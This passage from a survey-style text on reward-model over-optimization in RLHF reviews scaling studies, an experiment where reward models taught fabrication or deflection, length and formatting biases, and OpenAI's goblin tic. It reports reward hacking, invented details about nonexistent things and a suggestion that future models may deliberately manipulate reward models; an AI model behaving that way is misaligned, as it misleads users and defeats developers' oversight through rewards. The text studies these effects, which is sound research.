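More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Surprisingly, the larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and might be peculiar to their setup.

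The proxies trained on small datasets needed new examples, not just more training steps. A proxy that guesses at random has a test loss of log 2, or about 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many steps as those four passes, gave 0.655. Repeating the old examples did not raise the gold score at all.

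The researchers also suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether that loss came from model size or from training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives a reason to doubt it, since a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, did not always predict how well training against it worked. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more.

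### The KL penalty as early stopping

Adding a KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between distance and true quality. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, λ, in runs where the policy and proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. They found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Training without a penalty and stopping at the same distance would have given about the same gold reward.

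At any given distance, runs with a penalty earned more proxy reward but no more gold reward, so the penalty only widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers therefore turned it off in their other experiments. A penalty can still help a developer who doesn't know when to stop training, but choosing λ is then as hard as choosing a stopping point.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also has a built-in limit on how far the policy can move from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the original policy. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

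### Larger policies

In the games and simulators that Pan and colleagues studied, larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Gao and colleagues compared language-model policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited its reward model more. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The main comparison used a proxy with 12 million parameters, and a proxy with 3 billion gave similar results.

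Differences between the two sets of experiments could explain the contrast. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved the same distance from their starting point, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents after training, however far they had moved. Pan and colleagues also varied network size by a factor of at least 100, while Gao and colleagues used only two sizes of language model, one five times as large as the other, and could easily have missed a trend.

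The starting points also matter, because a fine-tuned language model can already write many kinds of fluent text before reinforcement learning begins. Even the smaller policy could probably produce most of the responses that fool a reward model, so extra size may have added few new ways to fool it. In the traffic simulator, by contrast, only the larger networks learned to leave the car on the ramp.

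Gao and colleagues suggest a related explanation. The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty works like Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior belief and the reward as new evidence. A larger policy provides a better prior because it imitates the human demonstrations more accurately. The reward model's mistakes are the same regardless of the policy's size.

Two studies from 2026 extended the comparison to more model sizes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with a weak AI model checking each answer against a list of criteria. A reference panel of judges checked the same criteria. For all three policies, the panel at first rejected about 39% of the criteria that the weak model newly marked as met, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The panel still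 rated the larger policies higher, much as Gao and colleagues would have predicted.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a more mixed pattern using reward models that write their judgements as text. When the reward model judged without reasoning first, larger policies reached higher quality at every size tested, as measured by a separate model. When it reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and two smaller policies were still near their best when the recording ended.

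This result does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, because it measures training in steps, not KL divergence. The larger policies may have moved further per step, although in the earlier experiments the 6-billion-parameter policy moved less per step than the smaller one. The paper says that its curves do not identify a cause. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps faces the risk that a larger policy may pass its peak sooner.

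### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and it has flaws of its own. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the 1.2-billion-parameter policy answers the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the response with the highest proxy score in each batch, for batches of increasing size.

| Samples (n) | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
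|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer is a sponge, which the policy gives with ten samples but not with more. The proxy scores a tornado higher, and the gold score correctly falls. But the gold model then scores the final answer, a pothole, above the sponge, which makes this wrong answer the best in the table by the experiment's own definition of true quality. Single questions are much noisier than the averages behind the curves, so this example is little evidence of how often the gold model makes such mistakes.

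These experiments can't detect mistakes that the gold model shares with the proxy. If a policy learned to exploit a flaw that both models share, the gold reward would rise and the run would look successful. In a later version of the paper, Gao and colleagues therefore say their method gives only a lower bound on over-optimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A proxy identical to the gold model would show no over-optimization, even if its scores matched human judgement poorly.

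Human raters can also be fooled, as they were by the robot that only appeared to grasp an object. Gao and colleagues cite that case as an example of another gap between what raters choose and what people want. Their experiments measure only the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels.

The results also come from one family of models, mostly with default training settings. The researchers saw similar-looking curves in WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, but did not study this in detail. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used the same basic design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

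Gao and colleagues did not expect any policy in their experiments to manipulate its reward model deliberately, because GPT-3-era models were not capable enough. They thought future systems might be, and that the smooth curves could then no longer hold. Their formulas describe policies that exploit a reward model's errors unintentionally, so they may not apply to a policy that can identify those errors.

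## Two equally accurate reward models that taught opposite habits

Scaling curves show how much quality a policy gains or loses as it moves away from its starting point, but not which behaviours it picks up. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the same policies against two reward models that were equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Policies trained against one of them invented details about things that do not exist, while policies trained against the other left most factual questions unanswered.

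### The design

The researchers used two small open models from different families, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Both received the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 conversations. These two models and a third, OLMo 2, then each wrote two responses per prompt for 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of user requests.

The gold reward was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the researchers also used it to determine which response in each pair counted as better. After dropping pairs with nearly equal scores, they had 111,515 comparisons for training and 5,892 for testing. They built one reward model on Qwen and one on Llama, and drew the training data for both from the same pool.

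Trained on 20,000 comparisons each, the Qwen reward models picked the better response in 86.6% of test pairs and the Llama models in 79.7%. To equalize accuracy, the researchers cut the Qwen training data to 3,000 comparisons. The two reward models they chose for reinforcement learning both scored 79.8%.

The researchers trained each policy against each reward model for 600 steps, with λ at 0.005. At each step the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts, and the algorithm made a response more likely if it scored above the average of the other seven. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which gave twelve trained policies.

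One of the gold models was built on Qwen and the other on Llama, so they might have favoured models from their own families. To check this, the researchers used two judges from Google's Gemma 4 family, which agreed with the gold reward on 85% and 86% of 444 test pairs. The two gold models agreed with each other on 91%. Claude Haiku 5.5, from another family, agreed with the gold reward on 87% of the pairs it decided, but on about a quarter of pairs its choice depended on which response came first.

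### Rent and the capture index

The study borrows its vocabulary from economics, where a firm earns *rent* when it gets income from a regulator without producing anything of matching value. Here the policy is the firm and the reward model is the regulator. A feature's *price* is its weight in the reward model, or how much the reward falls without it. Rent is the part of the proxy reward that the gold reward does not back:

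rent = proxy reward − gold reward

To make this subtraction meaningful, the researchers put both rewards on a common scale. Zero is the average score of responses from the three fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning, and one unit is the standard deviation of those scores. The *capture index* then gives the share of a policy's improvement that is rent:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

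Suppose training raises the proxy reward by 2.0 and the gold reward by 1.2. Rent then rises by 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the capture index is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4. An index of 0 would mean that the gold reward rose as much as the proxy, and an index above 1 would mean that the gold reward fell. The result was similar when the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model. Its gold reward rose from about 0.5 to 1.67, and its capture index was 0.41.

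The Qwen policy had nearly the same index, 0.43, when it trained on the Llama reward model. The Llama policy reached 0.61 on the Qwen reward model and 0.66 on the Llama one. The share of the gain that was rent depended much more on the policy than on the reward model. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the Llama policy's weaker starting point, which left less real quality to gain from training. That fits the formula for the ideal policy, which only reweights responses the starting policy can already produce. The Llama policy also moved further from its starting point, which may have contributed.

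Rent built up late in training. In the first run that paired the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The gold reward peaked around step 370 and then stayed flat, so almost all of the policy's proxy gains after that were rent. The amount seems reproducible, at least for this pairing. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three of these policies and three new ones for 50 more steps and found rent between 0.68 and 0.71 in all six.

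Policies were not measurably better at exploiting reward models from their own family, even though the two could share blind spots. When the researchers compared policies that had moved 4 nats from their starting points, the average capture index differed by 0.002 between same-family and mixed pairings, with a 95% interval from −0.100 to 0.101. The reward models did overrate responses from their own family, by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations relative to reward models from other families, but this bias existed before any optimization and did not increase the gains from further optimization.

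### Questions with no answer

UltraFeedback contains few questions that rest on a false premise or have no answer, so the researchers wrote separate tests, or *probes*. In about 300 prompts, they asked for details of invented studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, with names made from random syllables. In one, they asked for the main provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest model would reply that it cannot verify that such a law exists.

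The researchers gave the policies another 300 questions, which had known answers. Each question appeared in a neutral form and in versions where the user suggested or doubted an answer. A Gemma 4 judge labelled the responses, and the researchers checked 50 of the labels by hand and found one borderline.

The last column below shows how strongly a wrong suggestion pulled the policy. It gives the rise in the share of responses with a particular wrong answer when the user suggested that answer, counting only responses that gave either that answer or the correct one.

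| Policy | Reward model | Correct answer | No answer | Invented details | Pull of a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% | 57 points |
| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% | 64 points |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% | 49 points |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% | 67 points |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% | 52 points |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% | 60 points |

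The "correct answer" and "no answer" columns refer to the neutral questions, and the "invented details" column refers to the things that do not exist. Both policies invented details most of the time before reinforcement learning began. After training on the Qwen reward model, they did so almost always. The Llama reward model caused a larger change. The policies trained on it stopped inventing details in most cases, but they also stopped answering the neutral questions and typically explained how the user could look the answer up.

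Calling this honesty would be generous, because both policies lost many of their correct answers. When the Qwen policy trained on the Llama reward model, it became more selective but lost about half of its correct answers. Before training, it answered 90% of the neutral questions and got a little under half of those right. Afterwards, it answered 33% and got nearly two thirds of those right. The Llama policy lost almost all of its correct answers, getting 2% of questions right and leaving 98% unanswered.

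### What each reward model paid for

Neither reward model checked facts. Both had learned from the same kind of comparisons, in which the better answer usually also looks better, but they learned to reward different signs of quality. The Qwen reward model gave high scores to confident, specific statements, while the Llama reward model gave them to displays of diligence, such as advice on where to search.

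This was partly visible in the scores from before reinforcement learning. Among the starting Qwen policy's responses to the questions about nonexistent things, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The gold reward scored them 1.12 below it, so the Qwen reward model overvalued inventing by 1.58 standard deviations relative to the gold reward. The Llama reward model scored the two kinds of response equally. These comparisons are between different responses, which may also differ in length or layout, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of inventing details.

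For the Llama policy, the early scores would have been misleading. Among its starting responses, both reward models scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, the Qwen reward model by 0.73 and the Llama reward model by 0.56. These scores suggested that both reward models would encourage invention, but the policy's rate of invention fell from 95% to 30% when it trained on the Llama reward model.

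A likely explanation is that training produced a kind of response that the early comparison hardly covered. A plain admission of ignorance scored below a confident invention, but a long, helpful-looking guide to finding the answer may have scored above both. This is consistent with the scores after training, when the Llama reward model scored invented details 0.47 to 0.59 below the alternative in the Qwen policies trained on it. The researchers kept only the final version of each policy, so they could not check when the new kind of response appeared.

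### Why following the user did not grow

Giving in to a user's wrong suggestion carried a lot of rent too. Responses that did so had a gold reward 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than responses that did not, in every model tested. Yet training changed the pull of a wrong suggestion by less than 9 points in each of the four pairings. (The figure for the Llama policy trained on the Llama reward model is very uncertain, because that policy committed itself to so few answers.)

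The proxy rewards explain the difference. Both reward models scored responses that followed the wrong suggestion about the same as those that did not, with gaps between −0.21 and +0.18, so training did little to make this behaviour more or less common. All of its rent came from lower scores under the gold reward, which the policy never received.

A large rent is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn. It can mean that the reward model rewards a bad behaviour, in which case training will probably increase it, or only that the reward model fails to penalize the behaviour, in which case it stays about as common as it was. Wang, Du and colleagues conjecture that the policy would have learned to follow the user more often under a reward model that rewarded agreement, but they did not train on one.

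### Formatting and length

The researchers also measured how much rent came from surface features of the responses. They wrote eight rules that each deleted one feature, such as formatting, repeated sentences, disclaimers, closing summaries or lists of outside resources, and left every other word in place. They then rescored the shortened response. A feature's share of the rent is the drop in rent after deleting it, divided by the total rent gained in training.

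With the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the rent for the Qwen policy and 8% for the Llama policy. With the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4% for either policy, and lists of outside resources accounted for about 5%. These lists are consistent with the Llama reward model's tendency to reward advice on looking things up.

The Qwen policy learned to exploit formatting during training. At step 100, formatting's share of the rent was −20%, meaning that formatting raised the gold reward more than the proxy reward. By step 600, its share had reached 35%. Best-of-n selection from the starting policy produced no formatting rent, even with 256 samples.

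The researchers needed another method for length, because the deletions hardly shortened the responses. At each step, the three policies from the same pairing had written responses of different lengths to the same prompt. The researchers estimated how rent varied with length across these responses, then multiplied that estimate by the growth in length over training.

| Policy | Reward model | Rent removed by all eight rules together | Rent associated with length | Mean length at the end (tokens) |
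|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 30% | 22% | 420 |
| Qwen | Llama | 6% | 30% | 847 |
| Llama | Qwen | 12% | 14% | 308 |
| Llama | Llama | 9% | 22% | 553 |

Responses averaged about 220 tokens (words or parts of words) at the start. All eight rules together removed less rent from the first pairing than the formatting rule did alone. This is possible because deleting closing summaries usually increased rent, since the summaries added more to the gold reward than to the proxy.

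The gold reward rose slightly with length for the Qwen policies and fell for the Llama policies, which may mean that the Qwen policies were elaborating and the Llama policies were padding. The length estimates are correlational and overlap with formatting, since responses with more lists are usually longer. Even added together, the two columns account for only a quarter to a half of the rent. Some of the remainder presumably comes from content habits such as invention and deflection, which no deletion rule can isolate.

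### Why accuracy did not reveal the difference

Both reward models had 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs, the measure a developer would normally use to choose between them. But two models with that accuracy can make entirely different mistakes. Each is wrong on about 20% of the pairs, so they could disagree on as many as 40%.

The pairs that mattered were also rare. Suppose 1% of the test pairs compared an invented detail with an honest admission of ignorance. A reward model that got all of them wrong would score one percentage point lower on those pairs' account than a model that got them all right, and could make up the difference with slightly higher accuracy on the other 99%. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two scores, which determines how strong the training pressure is.

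A larger test set of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because its responses would still have come from policies before reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also warns about this kind of mismatch. In this study, the starting Qwen policy left only 10% of factual questions unanswered, so the test pairs probably contained few of the long deflections that the Llama reward model later rewarded.

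Earlier experiments had found similar divergence between far more closely related reward models. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a Google language model that differed only in their random seed, and built five reward models on each. Within each task and model size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy. The largest ones averaged 71.4% when judging summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Their disagreements grew as a policy trained against one of them.

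A reward model's accuracy partly predicts the quality of the resulting policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared ten reward models trained on labels deliberately corrupted to different degrees. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to policies of quite different quality. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested 13 reward models and found that versions of accuracy that account for the harm an error does gave better predictions, but concluded that reliable evaluation may require more than adjusting accuracy.

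More training data also reduced rent in the study by Wang, Du and colleagues. With best-of-n at 64 samples, the average capture index fell from 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. For a given policy, their two equally accurate reward models also had similar capture indices. Accuracy may therefore have predicted fairly well how much rent a policy would extract, but not how the policy would extract it.

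Quality checks on ordinary prompts would also have missed the habits. The Gemma judges preferred the final responses of the Qwen policies trained on the Qwen reward model to the starting policy's 67% of the time, but those same Qwen policies invented details in 97% of the probes.

### Where the difference may come from

The different preferences could come from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from Llama and Google's Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. They scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships higher.

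The underlying language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. Preference training narrowed the gap only during roughly its first third. It took about 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference, far more than the 3,000 and 20,000 used to train the two reward models that taught invention and deflection. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both other families after 100,000. These experiments concerned single words about values, though, not how a reward model treats invented facts.

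The study of invention and deflection does not settle the question either. The Llama reward model needed nearly seven times as much data to match the Qwen one's accuracy, so the two differed in training as well as in family. The study also used only one reward model from each family to train all twelve policies. Each reward model produced its habit reliably across three policy seeds, but another Qwen reward model, trained with a different seed or on more data, might favour something else. The results therefore do not establish that Qwen reward models in general encourage fabrication.

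The work is a preprint, and it tested policies and proxy reward models of only 1 to 2 billion parameters, in English. Larger models can recall more facts, so they may invent answers or deflect less often. The researchers found that formatting also increases in public models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but they did not run the probes on those models. They fixed the design of the probes in advance, but added the "no answer" measure after seeing the first results, when they realized that their original labels mixed wrong answers with deflections.

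## Style habits raised by rewards: length, lists and goblins

In chatbots, the most familiar effects of preference training are changes of style, especially longer answers. Researchers in several early RLHF studies noticed that answers grew longer during training but mostly dismissed this as a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from length alone.

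### How much of the gain was length

They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. The first, from WebGPT, contained pairs of answers to general questions, judged by people. The second, Stack, contained answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. The third, RLCD, contained conversations in which a model had written both replies, the worse one after being prompted to be, for example, unhelpful.

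To separate the effect of length from that of other qualities, the researchers sorted answers by length into 20-token bins. They compared the average reward in each bin before and after training, then averaged these gains, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result estimates how much the reward would have risen if answer lengths had not changed.

| Comparisons | Mean length before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, learned reward model | Win rate, length-only reward |
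|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% estimate for WebGPT is fragile, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When the researchers tripled the KL weight λ, the answers grew much less and the share was 15%. The Stack answers started close to the maximum length, which probably explains why about half of their reward gain came from something other than length.

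The last two columns show how often a panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's. For the final column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

A reward based only on length gives 1 to an answer of the target length and 0.5 to an answer half as long. Policies trained on this reward won about as often as policies trained on the learned reward models.

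The simulated annotators may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it hardly changed on Stack.

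The reward models favoured length much more consistently than their training data did. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched only 56% to 63% of the labels, but among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.55 to 0.72. The reward models had learned little from most comparisons and gave the two answers nearly equal scores. In the comparisons where they were confident, they mostly preferred the longer answer, even when the label favoured the shorter one.

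The researchers then removed comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the annotators preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had mostly learned to score longer answers higher. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

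These results come from small models and inaccurate reward models in 2023, so the percentages don't carry over to current chatbots. But *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) still lists length, formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied formatting with the same kind of deletion test as Wang, Du and colleagues. They took answers with a particular feature, removed it, and had reward models and AI judges choose between the two versions. The table shows how often four of the judges preferred the version with the feature, over 200 pairs per feature. A judge that ignored the feature would choose that version about 50% of the time.

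| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 65% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 27% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

All four judges favoured bold text, but they disagreed sharply about emojis and links. A policy trained against GPT-4 Turbo's choices would probably use more emojis, and one trained against FsfairX fewer. The win rates measure how consistently a judge favours a feature, not how much reward the feature adds.

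Another team retrained FsfairX to remove several known biases, producing OffsetBias. Formatting was not one of those biases, and the preference for lists grew from 69% in FsfairX to 84% in OffsetBias.

People also seem to prefer some of these style habits. In about 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Winning answers also contained more bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though not more emojis or links. This evidence is weaker than the deletion test, since the winning and losing answers also differed in content.

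A reward model can learn to prefer lists or bold text from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data without lists, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the better answer contained a list and the worse one was the same text without the list. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or at most about 100 pairs, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it reached 77.5%. Adding the same proportion of pairs that favored bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

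So few pairs were enough partly because of how the researchers designed them. The two answers in each pair differed only in format, so the reward model could fit the label only by giving the format a higher score. The rest of the data contained no lists that could have counteracted this. In an ordinary dataset, some plain answers would be preferred to formatted ones, which would offset some of the effect.

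Policies then amplified what the reward models had learned. The researchers trained the policies with PPO and *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. For DPO, the reward model ranked five of the policy's answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Bold text and lists became more common even with the reward model whose training data had contained neither.

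They became even more common when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score. One round of DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as a single pass over 60,000, while further rounds with fresh answers produced considerably more. Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the format raises reward more easily than improving the content, so a policy that keeps generating new answers learns to do it quickly.

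### Formatting in released models

The same pattern appears in publicly released models. Wang, Du and colleagues collected answers to 1,000 prompts from Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, using the versions of each saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at the end of training. The share of answers with formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points respectively during DPO. It then stayed flat through the final stage, which used automatically checked rewards, such as marks for correct answers, and no reward model.

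Many of OLMo 3's answers hit the length limit, but raising the limit changed these increases by less than one percentage point.

The formula for the ideal policy may explain the flat final stage. If a checker gives every correct answer the same reward, a correct answer with headings and a correct answer in plain prose keep their original probability ratio. The reward then provides little incentive to add formatting or to remove what the DPO stage added. However, this was not a controlled experiment, because the stages also used different prompts and data, which might account for some of the difference.

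Lambert argues in *Lecture 9*, part of a course based on his textbook, that style is a real source of value and is hard to separate from content. He compared answers to 16 prompts from Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models before and after DPO. The earlier answers tended to be a single block of prose, while the later ones kept the same facts but began with a definition and used headings and numbered lists. He considers the later answers easier to read. In Tülu 3, the DPO stage also improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

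The experiment with two equally accurate reward models partly supports his view. Early in training, formatting raised the gold reward more than the proxy reward, and it only later began to earn proxy reward without a matching gain in gold reward. But a judge who slightly prefers headings gives the policy no signal about when to stop adding them.

Lambert's example of going too far is Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. An "experimental chat version" ranked second on Chatbot Arena with long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The public version had a more ordinary tone and placed far lower when it later entered the ranking.

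### Goblins in ChatGPT

Researchers already knew to look for length and lists, but OpenAI found a much odder habit after it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

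The company did not find this especially alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and users noticed it too. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes phrases users had collected, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

OpenAI found that the goblins were concentrated in answers written with Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy placed an instruction before the conversation telling the model to be a playful and wise mentor. The published parts of this instruction call for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, but do not mention creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as answers without that personality.

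This made it unlikely that the model was following a fashion on the internet, which should have affected all personalities more evenly. But it did not show that training was responsible, because the instruction itself might have led the model to use the word.

The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to analyze answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task, because answers about a fantasy game would mention goblins under any reward. The reward that stood out was the part of the training objective that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined, though this figure does not show how much higher.

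### A reward for playfulness

OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. Rewarding a broad quality such as playfulness also reinforces whatever tends to accompany it in the model's own answers.

An invented example shows how much rewarding one trait can increase another that is correlated with it. Suppose half of a policy's answers are playful, 2% mention a goblin, and 90% of the goblin answers are playful. The reward is higher for playful answers but doesn't depend on whether they mention goblins. If training makes every answer playful without changing how often playful answers mention goblins, the share with goblins rises to 1.8 / 50, or 3.6%, so correlation alone less than doubles the habit. A much larger increase would require playful answers to be rare at the start, or the reward to be higher for mentioning goblins.

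OpenAI's comparison does not distinguish between these possibilities, because the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. The deletion test that Zhang and colleagues used for lists could distinguish them. If replacing "filthy little goblins" with "dirty" lowered the score of an otherwise identical answer, the phrase itself was raising the score. That effect might still come from using a comic metaphor rather than from the goblins in particular, so a second test could replace the goblins with another comic image.

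### The spread to other prompts

Goblins also appeared in conversations with users who had not chosen the Nerdy personality, although training applied the Nerdy reward only when that personality's instruction was present. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the instruction, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the rate with the instruction rose from 1% to 5%, for example, a rate of 0.02% without it would rise to about 0.1%.

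A real model uses the same network for every prompt, so a habit rewarded after one instruction can become more common after others too, unless something in training counteracts this. The formula for the ideal policy would not predict this spread, because it reweights the answers to each prompt separately. Under that formula, a reward that applies only to Nerdy prompts would leave the answers to all other prompts unchanged.

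The parallel rise is good evidence of such a transfer, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Another reward in the same run, applied to all prompts, could have raised both rates together. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

The company says the habit can also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples. If those answers contain goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to imitate them, regardless of the instruction that originally produced them. The model then mentions goblins more often, and some of those new answers may end up in later training data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation found related tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

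### Removing the reward

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words then became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. The drop confirms that the instruction brought out the habit, but it doesn't confirm that the reward had created it. The company also removed the reward from training and filtered examples with creature words out of its data.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI identified the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added a Codex instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. According to Mother Jones, Wired reported on this instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

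The habit persisted in GPT-5.5 without the personality that first made it noticeable. This doesn't establish how it carried over. The fine-tuning examples could have passed it on, but GPT-5.5's training began before the discovery, so the Nerdy reward may also have been part of that training.

The whole account comes from OpenAI, which alone has the rewards, training data and intermediate models needed to check it. OpenAI measured the concentration of creature words in Nerdy answers, the higher rewards they received, their parallel rise without the Nerdy instruction, and their presence in later training data. It inferred that the reward caused the rise, that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, and that reusing answers reinforced it. The direct test would be to repeat the training with only the Nerdy reward removed, but OpenAI does not report such a run. Later models can't easily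 substitute for this test because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so a decline in goblins would not show which change mattered more.

Outside researchers can test parts of the explanation on smaller models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how habits learned in fine-tuning carry over to other contexts, describes a dataset that teaches a model to mention goblins. The researchers sampled 10,000 user messages from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, had Qwen3-4B answer them given the opening words of the Nerdy instruction and a demand to include a goblin every time, and kept only the answers that complied. Training on these answers resembles OpenAI's reuse of goblin-filled examples, but it works by imitation, so it can't show whether a reward for playfulness would have produced the goblins.

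## User approval as the reward: flattery and misleading answers

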